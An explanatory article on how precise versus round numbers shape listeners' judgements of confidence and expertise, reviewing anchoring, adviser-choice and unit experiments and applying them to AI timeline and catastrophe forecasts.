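# How Precise Numbers Signal Confidence and Expertise

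## What counts as a precise number, and why it matters for forecasts

Anyone who reports an uncertain quantity has to decide how precisely to state it. An economist who thinks a recession next year is somewhat less likely than not could put the chance at 40 percent or at 37 percent. The difference would change few decisions, but listeners tend to hear 40 percent as a rough judgement and 37 percent as the result of a calculation or closer study, so they may think the economist who says 37 percent is better informed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which volunteers clearly preferred the more precise advisers. According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, precision may work as a cue for expertise unless people think it is unwarranted.

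What does a listener infer from "37 percent" beyond its value? The question is relevant to forecasts about advanced AI, where experts put numbers on events that have never happened and readers have little to judge a forecast by besides the number and the forecaster's name.

### Precision, accuracy, confidence and uncertainty

Precision here means how finely a speaker expresses a number, whether or not the number is correct. Accuracy is how close the number is to the truth. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, distinguish the two using two people's guesses at the height of Mount Everest, 9 km and 8,925 metres. The second guess is more accurate because it misses the surveyed height they use, 8,844.43 metres, by about 81 metres, while the first misses by about 156.

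Yet the second guess is worse in one sense. In the physical sciences, a measurement carries an implied error of half the smallest division on the instrument, so a ruler marked in millimetres gives lengths to within half a millimetre either way. Listeners can apply the same convention to speech. Someone who says 8,925 metres then commits to a height between 8,924.5 and 8,925.5 metres, a range that misses the true height by about 80 metres. Someone who says 9 km commits only to a height between 8.5 and 9.5 km, a range that includes the true height.

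Under the same convention, a speaker who says 37 percent suggests a probability between 36.5 and 37.5 percent. A speaker who thinks in steps of ten points and says 40 percent may mean anything from 35 to 45. Since 37 lies inside that range, the economist who says 40 and the one who says 37 may not disagree.

Confidence is the speaker's own sense of being right, and it need not vary with the precision of their numbers. Welsh and colleagues had 40 people learn a set of facts, then answer questions whose answers were four-digit numbers and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Seven of the 40 gave every answer to the last digit even though their confidence ratings varied from question to question, so a listener could not have detected that variation from the digits alone.

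The width of a speaker's uncertainty is the range in which they think the truth lies. Oil and gas companies often ask engineers directly for a range that is 80 percent sure to contain the true value. Someone can be very confident and still give a wide range, as a geologist might who is certain that a field holds between 100 and 500 million barrels. The ends of such a range are probably approximate too. As Welsh and colleagues observe about a range of 100 to 500, it is hard to believe that both ends fell on multiples of 100 by chance.

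"A 37 percent chance of recession" already expresses uncertainty about the recession. The number's precision, which implies a range from 36.5 to 37.5 percent, indicates how firmly the speaker has settled on that probability. A round number can also be exact. Further study would not change the 50 percent chance that a fair coin lands heads. But someone might also say 50 percent about an election in an unfamiliar country, then change it to 20 percent after an hour's reading.

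Accuracy is also harder to judge. Whether or not the recession comes, the outcome is compatible with both 37 and 40 percent. Only a series of forecasts can show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

### Why 40 is looser than 37

The half-unit convention doesn't settle how to read a round number, because a speaker who counts in single points can also say 40 and mean 39.5 to 40.5. Listeners still lean towards the looser reading. *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, by the linguist Krifka, considers why, starting with a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it comically exact. Nobody would find a sign saying 100 metres odd, since drivers would take it as approximate.

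Krifka (2007), in *Approximation as Strategic Communication*, illustrates the asymmetry with the sentence "There were forty people at the workshop." Suppose that each attendance figure near forty has a probability of 0.02, and that speakers are equally likely to be talking exactly or approximately. The exact reading of "forty" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The approximate reading covers the nine values from 36 to 44, so its probability is 0.5 × 9 × 0.02 = 0.09. The listener does best to assume the approximate reading, which is nine times as probable.

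Listeners take "thirty-eight" to mean exactly thirty-eight, because a speaker who meant "roughly thirty-eight" could have said "forty", which is shorter and, at that level of roughness, means practically the same.

The derivation doesn't assume that people generally prefer to be vague, and context can override it. As Krifka points out, someone who offers a car for one thousand euros will not accept less from a buyer who argues that round numbers are approximate. The derivation also supports only the conclusion that the economist means exactly 37 percent. The listener has to infer separately that she knows enough to be exact.

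### Digits and roundness

There are several ways to count how precise a number looks. Decimal places are the digits after the decimal point. They depend on the unit, so 37 percent has none, while the same probability written as 0.37 has two. Significant figures are the digits that show a number's size, excluding zeros that only mark the place. Both 37 percent and 0.37 have two significant figures, while 0.08 percent has only one, even though it has two decimal places.

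Zeros at the end of a whole number make its precision unclear. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, note that 5,000 could come from rounding to the nearest thousand, hundred or ten, and that nobody can tell which without more context. They therefore count "leading digits", the digits before the trailing zeros, because a reader can see those at a glance. They also retell a story about a survey team that arrived at a height of exactly 29,000 feet for Everest but reported 29,002 so that people would not think the figure was rounded.

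A round number is one that falls on a coarse step of the scale in use. For percentages, the coarse steps are usually multiples of ten, with multiples of five somewhat less coarse. For clock time, they are quarters and halves of an hour, so people hear "Mary waited for forty-five minutes" as approximate and "Mary waited for forty minutes" as precise, even though forty ends in a zero. Similarly, a child's age sounds approximate when given as eighteen months and precise when given as twenty. According to Krifka, "15 minutes" on a scale of quarter hours covers everything from 7.5 to 22.5 minutes.

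For rare events the step has to shrink with the number. If a forecaster gives an event a chance of 0.4 percent, the decimal point makes the figure look fine-grained. Relative to its size, though, it is as coarse as 40 percent rounded to the nearest ten, as the half-unit convention shows:

| Stated figure | Step in use | Implied interval | Width relative to the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 point | 36.5–37.5% | 2.7% |
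| 40% | 1 point | 39.5–40.5% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 5 points | 37.5–42.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 10 points | 35–45% | 25% |
| 0.4% | 0.1 point | 0.35–0.45% | 25% |

Rounding every probability to a whole percentage point would barely change 37.2 percent but would turn 0.4 percent into zero.

False precision means stating more digits than the evidence behind a number supports, so counting digits alone cannot reveal it. Even one significant digit may be too many for a guess about the next century, though a census may support more than three. Publication guidelines in several fields recommend two or three significant digits for results. Nguyen and colleagues report statisticians' warnings that extra digits lead people to over-interpret findings.

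However, rounding can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is 31.5 percent, but she holds it loosely. A contributor to *confidence confusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that she will mislead most audiences either way, because saying 31.5 percent overstates her confidence and saying 30 percent misstates her best estimate. With a technical audience, she can avoid both problems by saying 31.5 percent, plus or minus 2.5.

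### Anchors and adjustments

Much of the research on precise numbers comes from studies of bargaining, which use the terms "anchor" and "adjustment". Suppose the owner of a used car asks $5,000 for it. The buyer is unsure what the car is worth, so he works down from the asking price and offers $4,500. The asking price is the anchor, an initial number that pulls later estimates or offers towards it. The adjustment is the difference between the anchor and the estimate or counteroffer that follows, here $500.

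Now suppose the owner asks $4,985. The buyer might offer $4,800, an adjustment of only $185. These sums are invented, but researchers look for this kind of smaller adjustment because it means the asking price has a stronger pull. Here, the owner who asked for slightly less would get a better offer.

Forecasts can act as anchors, as asking prices do in haggling. A reader who sees a forecast of 37 percent and settles on 30 has adjusted by seven points. But the comparison is loose, because a buyer knows that the seller wants a high price and has good reason to push back. A reader may not know whether a forecaster wants anything, and the two don't have to agree on a figure.

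### AI timelines and catastrophe estimates

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined this as an AI system on the market that beats a strong professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

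The three-year difference between 2047 and 2050 is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. They put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier, so the middle half of their forecast covers 26 years. The second date, 2047, looks more exact than 2050 because it isn't a round number.

More recent forecasts can be far shorter. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their milestone differs from the institute's, so the two dates do not directly conflict. Their calculations put the milestone anywhere from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on the method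 and its assumptions, and their headline forecast gives only a whole year, qualified by "likely".

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put this at 0.08 percent by 2030, a figure with two decimal places but only one significant digit. If progress is rapid, the median was 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

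In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In public debate such estimates are often called p(doom). The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it; she calls such numbers hunches with a percent sign. She objects to using any number in place of words, not to false precision in particular, since "above 10 percent" is about as round as a percentage gets. Whether 12.4 percent would persuade more people than 10 percent is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

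### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments can isolate the effect of the digits by randomly assigning people to see a round or a precise figure in otherwise identical messages. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must then come from the figure. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 1,300 people, who read news snippets containing either the original numbers or rounded versions, such as 3,792 or 4,000 square feet of gallery space. Readers then tried to recall the numbers, and the researchers counted an answer as approximately correct if it was within 10 percent of the original. Readers of the rounded versions were more likely to give an approximately correct answer, by more than 20 percentage points. Precise digits made the numbers harder to remember even roughly, but the test did not measure whom readers believed.

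If people in an experiment respond differently to 37 percent than to 40 percent, the cause could be that 37 is lower, rather than its precision. A careful design also tests a precise number above 40, such as 43, and checks whether responses to 37 and 43 differ from responses to 40 in the same way. Even this design is limited, because participants usually have little to lose by trusting the wrong adviser.

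Market data come from people who have something to lose. Records of house sales or company takeovers show what buyers paid after seeing a precise or a round price. But the sellers chose those prices. Someone who lists a house at $497,300 may know the local market better than a neighbour who asks $500,000, or may be more stubborn, and either could affect the sale even if the buyer never noticed the digits.

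To find out whether a forecaster who says 37 percent knows more than one who says 40, researchers have to compare many forecasts with what happened. Experiments on listeners and sale prices can't settle the question. If rounding the forecasts to the nearest ten makes them no less accurate, the extra digits carried no useful information. The test takes a lot of forecasts. Among 100 independent events that each have a true chance of 37 percent, the share that happens will typically differ from 37 percent by about five points through luck alone, which is more than the three-point difference between 37 and 40. It takes roughly a thousand such events to bring two standard errors, the usual margin for chance, down to three points. There will never be that many AI catastrophes to count, so any evidence on whether the extra digits in forecasts of them are informative has to come from the forecasters'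 record on other questions.

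## Why listeners take precision as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists have two main explanations for why an economist's forecast of a 37 percent chance of recession influences listeners more than a forecast of 40 percent. The first, the competence account, is that listeners infer that a speaker who gives a precise number is better informed. The second, the scale account, is that a precise number makes listeners think in smaller steps, which keeps their own estimates close to it, largely regardless of their opinion of the speaker.

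### Grice's maxims

The competence account draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation depends on unspoken norms of cooperation. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) set out his four maxims in *The power of precise numbers*. Speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more (quantity), say only what they know to be true and accurate (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation), and avoid making their words more complicated than necessary (manner). People often break these norms, but listeners assume that the speaker is trying to follow them and interpret what they hear accordingly.

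For the recession forecast, quality means that the economist shouldn't say 37 percent unless she has some reason to prefer it to 35 or 40. Quantity means that she shouldn't give the finer figure unless someone can use it. If she says 37, a listener who assumes that she is cooperating can conclude that her evidence is good enough to distinguish it from 40. If she says 40, the listener can infer that she probably doesn't know more exactly or that a more exact figure wouldn't matter.

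Listeners can also infer something about the event itself from a precise number. Zhang and Schwarz asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon, which gave the winner's time as either 2 hours 48 minutes or 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Neither report mentioned the runner-up, yet 82 percent thought the more precise one was more likely to convey a close finish, presumably because hundredths of a second wouldn't be worth reporting if the winner had been minutes ahead.

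Taking precision as a sign of knowledge assumes that the speaker chose the digits and did so to inform, but a seller may choose them to impress. Listeners may also infer something other than knowledge from a number, as when a buyer takes a round asking price as a sign that the seller is eager to sell.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose half the people forecasting some event are informed. These informed forecasters give a non-round figure 80 percent of the time, about what you would expect if they reported to the nearest percentage point and multiples of five counted as round. The uninformed half mostly give figures like 30 or 50 percent, and give a non-round one only 10 percent of the time.

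Among 200 such speakers, 80 informed and 10 uninformed ones give a non-round figure. A listener who hears "37 percent" is hearing one of these 90, so the chance that the speaker is informed rises from 50 percent to 80/90, or 89 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of speakers who are informed, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which informed and uninformed speakers give non-round figures, this chance is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

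If the uninformed speakers learn that precise numbers impress people and start giving them 60 percent of the time, 140 people will give precise numbers. Only 80 of them are informed, so the chance that a listener is hearing an informed speaker is only 57 percent.

| How often uninformed speakers give a non-round figure | Chance the speaker is informed, after a non-round figure | Chance the speaker is informed, after a round figure |
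|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

The share of informed speakers also matters. If only one speaker in ten is informed, a non-round figure raises the chance that a given speaker is informed from 10 percent to 47 percent when the uninformed rarely use such figures, but only to 13 percent when they use them 60 percent of the time. Listeners should therefore be much less impressed by a non-round figure such as 37 when few people know much about the question.

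These rates are invented, but they show how fragile the signal is. Saying 37 is as easy as saying 40, so little prevents an uninformed speaker from saying 37. The inference works only if most people round when they are unsure, and Welsh and colleagues found that some don't.

### The dispute over round numbers

In Krifka's derivation, "forty" is nine times as likely to be approximate as exact, so he predicts that listeners take round numbers as approximate by default. Other linguists disagree. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) tests his view against the claim that people take every number as exact unless something marks it as approximate.

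Ariel had argued in earlier work that people hear numbers as exact. A word like "nice" can loosely mean "kind of nice" because its nearest alternative is some distance away in meaning. The number 40 can't be used as loosely because 39 and 41 are right beside it. Usage offers some support, since "about three" is roughly 600 times as common as "exactly three" in one large collection of English texts. If people already heard numbers as approximate, speakers would have less need for "about" and more for "exactly".

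Katzir and Ariel compared round numbers such as 30 with "sharp" ones such as 32 in four experiments. In one, 420 people read sentences like "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", learned the true count, and judged whether each sentence was a reasonable description. When the count was off by three or seven, they were more forgiving of round numbers than of sharp ones. So people know that speakers use round numbers loosely.

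They did not seem to apply that knowledge when interpreting a sentence. Another 420 people saw the same material but judged whether the speaker was right, and they accepted only 15 percent of the sentences that were off by three. Roundness made little difference, except that when the true count was lower than the stated one, people accepted round numbers 15 percent of the time and sharp ones 6 percent. In another experiment, 236 people judged whether a speaker who said "30 marbles" had meant 27 to 33. They accepted such ranges 10 percent of the time after a plain number, round or sharp, and 86 percent of the time after "about". When the researchers replaced the range with "close to 30", people accepted it 37 percent of the time after a plain number, again with no credible difference between round and sharp numbers.

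These were counts of marbles and books, and nothing indicated why anyone wanted to know them. Katzir and Ariel mention an earlier experiment by Beltrama and Schwarz that used measurements instead. In it, 35 to 45 percent of participants, depending on how the speaker came across, accepted a figure such as 200 as right when the true value was 207.06. A probability is more like a measurement than a count, so Krifka may be closer to right about forecasts than about marbles.

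The competence account can hold even if he is wrong, because it requires only that listeners know that people without exact knowledge tend to pick round numbers. The marble experiment suggests that listeners know this. The other results raise the possibility that listeners don't stop to ask why a speaker said 40. If so, they may not ask why she said 37 either, and precision would have to influence them in some other way.

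### The scale account

Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, proposed a mechanism that involves no reasoning about the speaker. They suppose that people move away from the anchor in a series of mental steps. A precise anchor brings to mind a finer scale, so the same number of steps covers less distance. Scientific American's *Why Things Cost $19.95* illustrates this with a toaster. A shopper who sees a price of $20 wonders whether the toaster is worth $19 or $18, while one who sees $19.95 thinks in nickels and dimes and might settle on $19.75.

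In one of Janiszewski and Uy's scenarios, people imagined buying a plasma television and estimated what it had cost the retailer. Some saw a price of $5,000, others $4,988 and others $5,012. Those who saw $5,000 guessed much lower costs than either other group, so the size of the number can't explain the difference. They also tended to answer in round numbers, as the scale account predicts. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, reports that 73 percent of answers in Janiszewski and Uy's work were round after a round price, compared with 49 percent after a precise price just below it and 46 percent after one just above.

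Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* goes through the studies one by one. Each F value in the table measures the differences between groups relative to the variation within them, and would typically be around 1 by chance alone.

| Study | Data | What varied besides precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 students | Nothing | Effect of precision, F = 10.94 |
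| 2 | 85 students | Narrow or broad range of plausible values | Effect of precision, F = 22.23 |
| 3 | 45 students | Extra information that made the round anchor credible | Precise anchor still stronger, F = 20.80 |
| 4a | 59 people | Weak or strong reason to adjust | Precision mattered more with a strong reason, F = 6.88 |
| 4b | 149 people | Reason to adjust, varied less directly | F = 4.01 |
| 5 | 12,581 home sales | Not an experiment | List-price precision related to sale price, F = 23.88 |

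Study 3 counts against the competence account. If a round price has less influence because it seems to be based on little knowledge, then vouching for it should narrow the gap, but the precise price was still clearly more influential.

Study 4a tested the idea of steps more directly. Suppose people adjust in steps of $500 from a round price and $50 from a precise one. After two steps, they have moved $1,000 from the round price and $100 from the precise one, a gap of $900. After four steps, the gap is $1,800. Anything that makes people adjust further should therefore widen the gap. The researchers gave some participants a scenario hinting that the cost was only slightly below the price, and gave others the scenario without the hint. On a standardised scale, the gap in adjustment between round and precise anchors was 0.53 with the hint and 1.02 without it.

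That result has not held up. *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, describes a replication by Chandler. The entry is dated 2023, but the work was part of a large replication project that reported in 2015. Chandler found that people adjusted less from precise anchors (F = 6.28) and much more when they had a strong reason to adjust (F = 71.06). But having a strong reason did not widen the gap in adjustment between precise and less precise anchors (F < 1 for the interaction). FORRT records the replication as a success because the central claim about precision held. Replication Index calls that a coding mistake because the widening gap was the original study's key finding. Both descriptions fit the data. Precise anchors do seem to reduce adjustment, but the best evidence that they do so by making people adjust in smaller steps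 is now weak.

Later work has also cast doubt on the steps themselves. If people move away from an anchor bit by bit, stopping them early should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors that were far too high or too low. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after high anchors than after low ones. A time limit cut the median time spent from 266 seconds to 124 but did not significantly increase the anchors' effect, and the other three studies found no effect of time either.

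Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the stepwise model, but they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach. They cite an experiment by Frech and colleagues in which people negotiating a price wrote down each step of their thinking and moved steadily in one direction. Asking people for their steps may cause them to think in steps, though. It's also possible that people adjust within a second or so, in which case a two-minute limit wouldn't interrupt the adjustment.

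A weaker version of the scale account doesn't need a series of steps. Perhaps people who see $5,000 simply answer in round numbers. The cost has to be below the price, so they can't answer $5,000, and the next round number down is much lower. Without that limit, rounding wouldn't push their answers down, since someone who thinks the television cost $4,800 could round up to $5,000 as easily as down to $4,500.

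### Numbers from a person and from a computer

The accounts make different predictions about numbers that nobody chose. A price of $29.75 should call up the same fine scale regardless of its source, but if precision works through inferences about a speaker, it should lose its effect when there is no speaker.

Zhang and Schwarz tested this with 112 Americans recruited online, who estimated what retailers pay for a DVD drive. Half saw the price at a major retailer, either $30 or $29.75. The other half picked three retailers from a list of five, saw a message that the computer was fetching price data, and then saw one of the same two prices, presented as the average at those shops.

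| Source of the price | Estimated cost below $30 | Estimated cost below $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

Precision cut the adjustment by more than 40 percent when the price came from the retailer and had no reliable effect when it came from the computer. This fits the worked inference, because an average is usually non-round whether the data behind it are good or bad, so its digits are not evidence of knowledge. However, the two conditions also differed in the kind of price, since the retailer gave its own price and the computer gave an average across shops that the participants had picked. The statistical evidence that precision worked differently in the two conditions was also modest (p < 0.04).

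Their next experiment kept a human source and varied whether the extra digit was relevant. Participants, mostly undergraduates, read that LeBron James ranked fifth on a list of 110 leading basketball players, with a shooting percentage of either 50.2 or 50. Some then estimated the percentage for Steve Nash, who ranked eighth, and others estimated it for Carmelo Anthony, who ranked 108th. A tenth of a point might help in comparing James with Nash, but it is no use in comparing him with Anthony, who ranked about a hundred places lower. After dropping nine people, the researchers analysed 95 answers. The average estimate for Nash was 47.3 percent after the precise figure and 41.0 percent after the round one. The averages for Anthony were 27.9 and 32.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

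A follow-up with 70 students showed that people guessing about Anthony had not ignored James's percentage. Students who knew nothing about it put Anthony at 42 percent, while those who had seen it put him at 32.5 percent if the figure was precise and 34.0 percent if it was round. The extra digit in the precise figure did not influence their guesses.

The Anthony result is hard to explain with the scale account. Moving from fifth place to 108th takes more adjustment than moving to eighth, so smaller steps should have produced a bigger gap, as they did in Janiszewski and Uy's Study 4a. Instead, the 6.3-point gap disappeared. Each group had only about two dozen people, so the result needs repeating. It is also better evidence for Grice's maxim of relation than for the role of competence, and Zhang and Schwarz report no ratings of how well informed the sources seemed. But in their earlier experiments,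 with units such as days and years, precision also stopped mattering when people doubted the speaker's trustworthiness or expertise.

Zhang and Schwarz regard the accounts as compatible. They suggest that people may well use a finer mental scale for precise numbers, but have no reason to form one when the digits seem uninformative from the start.

### Other explanations, and a warning that failed

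Buyers may also respond to precise prices because they misjudge the amount. *The Price Precision Effect* reports that people judge precise prices to be smaller than round ones of similar size, even rating $395,425 below $395,000. A buyer who makes that mistake would offer more for a precisely priced house without drawing any conclusion about the seller.

An experiment with 1,809 people suggests that precise prices do more than look small. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Precision in a Seller's Market*, had them make offers for apartments in a market where buyers usually offered either less or more than the asking price. When buyers usually offered less, precise prices drew offers about $7,000 to $8,000 higher on average than round prices did. When buyers usually offered more, precise prices drew offers about $4,000 to $6,000 lower. If precise prices only looked small, offers should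 have gone up in both markets. Instead they moved closer to the asking price, which both the competence and scale accounts predict. An exploratory analysis favoured the scale account, since buyers answered precise prices with more precise offers.

The competence account also implies that people should discount precision once they suspect it is a trick. In the worked example, that suspicion cut 89 percent to 57. Thorsteinson tested this with a salary offer. In his first study, 292 people imagined a job interview that ended with an offer of $40,000 or $39,982. Some of those with the precise offer also read that companies use overly precise offers to keep counteroffers low, and that they suspected this company of doing so.

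The average counteroffer was $46,416 after the round offer, $43,800 after the precise one and $43,372 after the precise one with the warning. People had taken in the warning, because it made them more likely to negotiate (57 percent, against 40 percent without it), but it didn't weaken the effect of the precise number on their counteroffers. Two more studies, the second with a stronger warning, gave the same result.

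Thorsteinson also asked how much thought and effort the interviewer seemed to have put into the offer. In the first study, neither these ratings nor the roundness of the counteroffers accounted for the effect, although tests with professional negotiators have favoured the competence explanation. One reason may be that everyone in that study read that the offer was based on an analysis of industry norms, so its precision added little. The offer's perceived fairness did statistically link its precision to the counteroffers in all three studies. In the first, though, this link appeared only among people who had read the warning, and it slightly raised their counteroffers, so it can't explain why the precise offer drew smaller ones.

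## Experiments on estimates, advice and predictions

In the anchoring experiments, researchers infer how people interpreted a number from the number they gave in response. A more direct method is to ask people how sure a speaker seems, or to let them choose whose advice to take. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer did both in a 2014 paper.

### Choosing advisers by their digits

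In the first experiment, 187 undergraduates read ten questions with numerical answers and estimated how confident the person who gave each answer was. They thought people who used more significant digits were more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) gives the example of a distance stated as either 2,611 or 2,600 miles. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of 20.85 miles against 21, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on zeros at the end.

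The researchers then paid 163 people to play a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players guess what things cost. Players saw suggestions from the audience, such as $60 or $63, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise figures.

The experiments measured perceived confidence and the choice of an adviser, not belief in a probability forecast. Someone might know the true value of a distance or a price, but nobody can look up the chance of a recession. The players also had little except the precision of the numbers to distinguish one adviser from another. Even a faint impression can decide such a choice, so a clear preference need not mean a big difference in trust. But readers of online forecasts are often in a similar position. Oppenheimer argued that people usually judge confidence from things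 like eye contact and posture, which are missing from e-mail and social media.

People often infer that someone who seems confident is knowledgeable, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) summarise research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. They also cite Radzevick and Moore (2011), in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates, so the evidence for this preference isn't limited to the price game.

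### One year or 52 weeks

Going from 2,600 to 2,611 miles changes the amount as well as the precision. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, avoided this by changing only the unit. They told 90 students that a construction project would take 1 year, 12 months or 52 weeks, and had them circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The table compares the average windows between those dates with the windows the half-unit convention would imply.

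| Stated duration | Window under the half-unit convention | Average window the students gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 365 days | 140 days |
| 12 months | about 30 days | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 7 days | 84 days |

The convention correctly predicts the direction of the effect but greatly overstates its size. It implies that the window for "1 year" should be about 52 times as wide as the window for "52 weeks", but the students made it only 1.7 times as wide. They were also using what they knew about building projects, since their latest dates were further from the announced date than their earliest ones, whatever the unit. If listeners treat probabilities similarly, they will take 37 percent as somewhat firmer than 40 percent but won't assume that the forecaster has ruled out 36.

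In a similar study, 267 people imagined that a dealership had told them how long a complicated car repair would take, and estimated the shortest and longest they might wait. The two estimates differed by an average of 24.8 days after "1 month", 20.6 after "30 days" and 20.3 after "31 days". No month is longer than 31 days, so the narrower range wasn't just a response to hearing a shorter time.

Units also affected what people chose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 36 people how long the battery in a GPS device would last. They expected 89 minutes from a battery advertised as lasting "up to 2 hours" and 106 minutes from one advertised as lasting "up to 120 minutes". Another 84 people imagined a 90-minute hike in difficult terrain and chose between renting a device with a two-hour battery for $15 and one with a three-hour battery for $25. The share who chose the cheaper device was 57 percent when the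 descriptions used minutes and 26 percent when they used hours.

Zhang and Schwarz accept that the size of the numbers could explain the battery estimates taken alone, since 120 is bigger than 2 and may make a battery seem to last longer. But it can't explain the calendar study, where the bigger numbers led to narrower windows.

### When listeners doubt the source

If listeners infer knowledge from a fine-grained unit, they should stop doing so when the speaker couldn't have that knowledge. Zhang and Schwarz had 128 people read that a carmaker would release a new kind of car in "2 years" or "104 weeks". Half were told that the news came from the company's chief research officer, who had a reputation for good project planning, and the rest that it was a rumour from a fan website.

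People then estimated how long any delay would last. When the source was the research officer, those told "2 years" gave an average of 17.6 months and those told "104 weeks" gave 9.6 months. When the source was the rumour, the averages were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the source changed the effect was weak for this question (p = 0.08) and a little stronger for a question about how likely the car was to arrive on time (p < 0.05).

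A smaller study gave a clearer result. Sixty-five people imagined a power cut in which the electricity company promised to restore power within either "4 days" or "96 hours". Some read that the company had spent 11 years on a list of the most trustworthy companies, while others read that it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports. Everyone estimated the chance that power would return within three days and the chance that it would return on the fourth day.

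| Promise from the trusted company | Power back within three days | Power back on the fourth day |
|---|---|---|
| "4 days" | 43% | 26% |
| "96 hours" | 17% | 49% |

With the dishonest company, the unit made no reliable difference. Each group had only about 16 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the interaction between unit and trust was strong (p < 0.005).

The finer unit made people expect the car sooner and the electricity later. Both changes brought their expectations closer to what was announced, so the finer unit wasn't just making people optimistic. These results favour the competence account, since the company's honesty has no role in the scale account.

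However, changing the unit differs somewhat from adding digits. The number 120 is still round in minutes, and few people would say "104 weeks" in ordinary conversation, so listeners may have wondered about the choice of unit. A forecaster who goes from 40 to 37 percent changes the value but keeps the unit.

### "Forty-nine", "fifty" and "about fifty" minutes

*The Effect of Precision and Context on Social Perception* (2019) describes an experiment by linguists on what else people infer about someone who speaks precisely. In it, 97 people read short dialogues and rated the person answering. In one dialogue, a driver nearly out of petrol asks for the nearest station and is told that it is 4 miles away in one version and 4.14 miles away in another. Participants rated speakers who used the more precise numbers as more intelligent and articulate, but also as more pedantic and pretentious, with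 the largest effect on pretentiousness.

Ratings of how confident and knowledgeable the speakers seemed rose only slightly overall, by amounts that could be due to chance. By contrast, the 187 students thought precise answers came from more confident people. The students were judging only confidence and saw only an answer, which may have led them to look for signs of confidence in the digits. In the dialogues, people rated ten qualities of someone giving directions.

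Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, added "about fifty minutes" to the comparison between "forty-nine minutes" and "fifty minutes", because a plain "fifty minutes" may be exact or approximate. Participants read a remark that included a quantity, such as how long the train to the airport takes, and rated the speaker on seven-point scales. The researchers combined the ratings into scores for status (intelligent, articulate, confident and trustworthy), likeability (likeable, friendly, cool and laid-back) and pedantry (pedantic and uptight).

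After the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension check, the first experiment had 155 participants and the second had 810. In the second, each person saw a single illustrated conversation, which made the numbers stand out more.

| Score | "Forty-nine" | "Fifty" | "About fifty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, experiment 1 | 5.01 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Status, experiment 2 | 5.16 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
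| Likeability, experiment 1 | 4.37 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Likeability, experiment 2 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 4.84 |
| Pedantry, experiment 1 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| Pedantry, experiment 2 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 3.49 |

Precise speakers seemed higher in status than those who said "about", but also less likeable and more pedantic. However, saying "forty-nine" didn't reliably raise a speaker's status over saying a plain "fifty" in either experiment. This may be because "about" lowers a speaker's status and precision doesn't raise it. Beltrama and colleagues also consider the possibility that speakers who use a plain round number gain some of the status of precise speakers, because listeners can take the number as exact.

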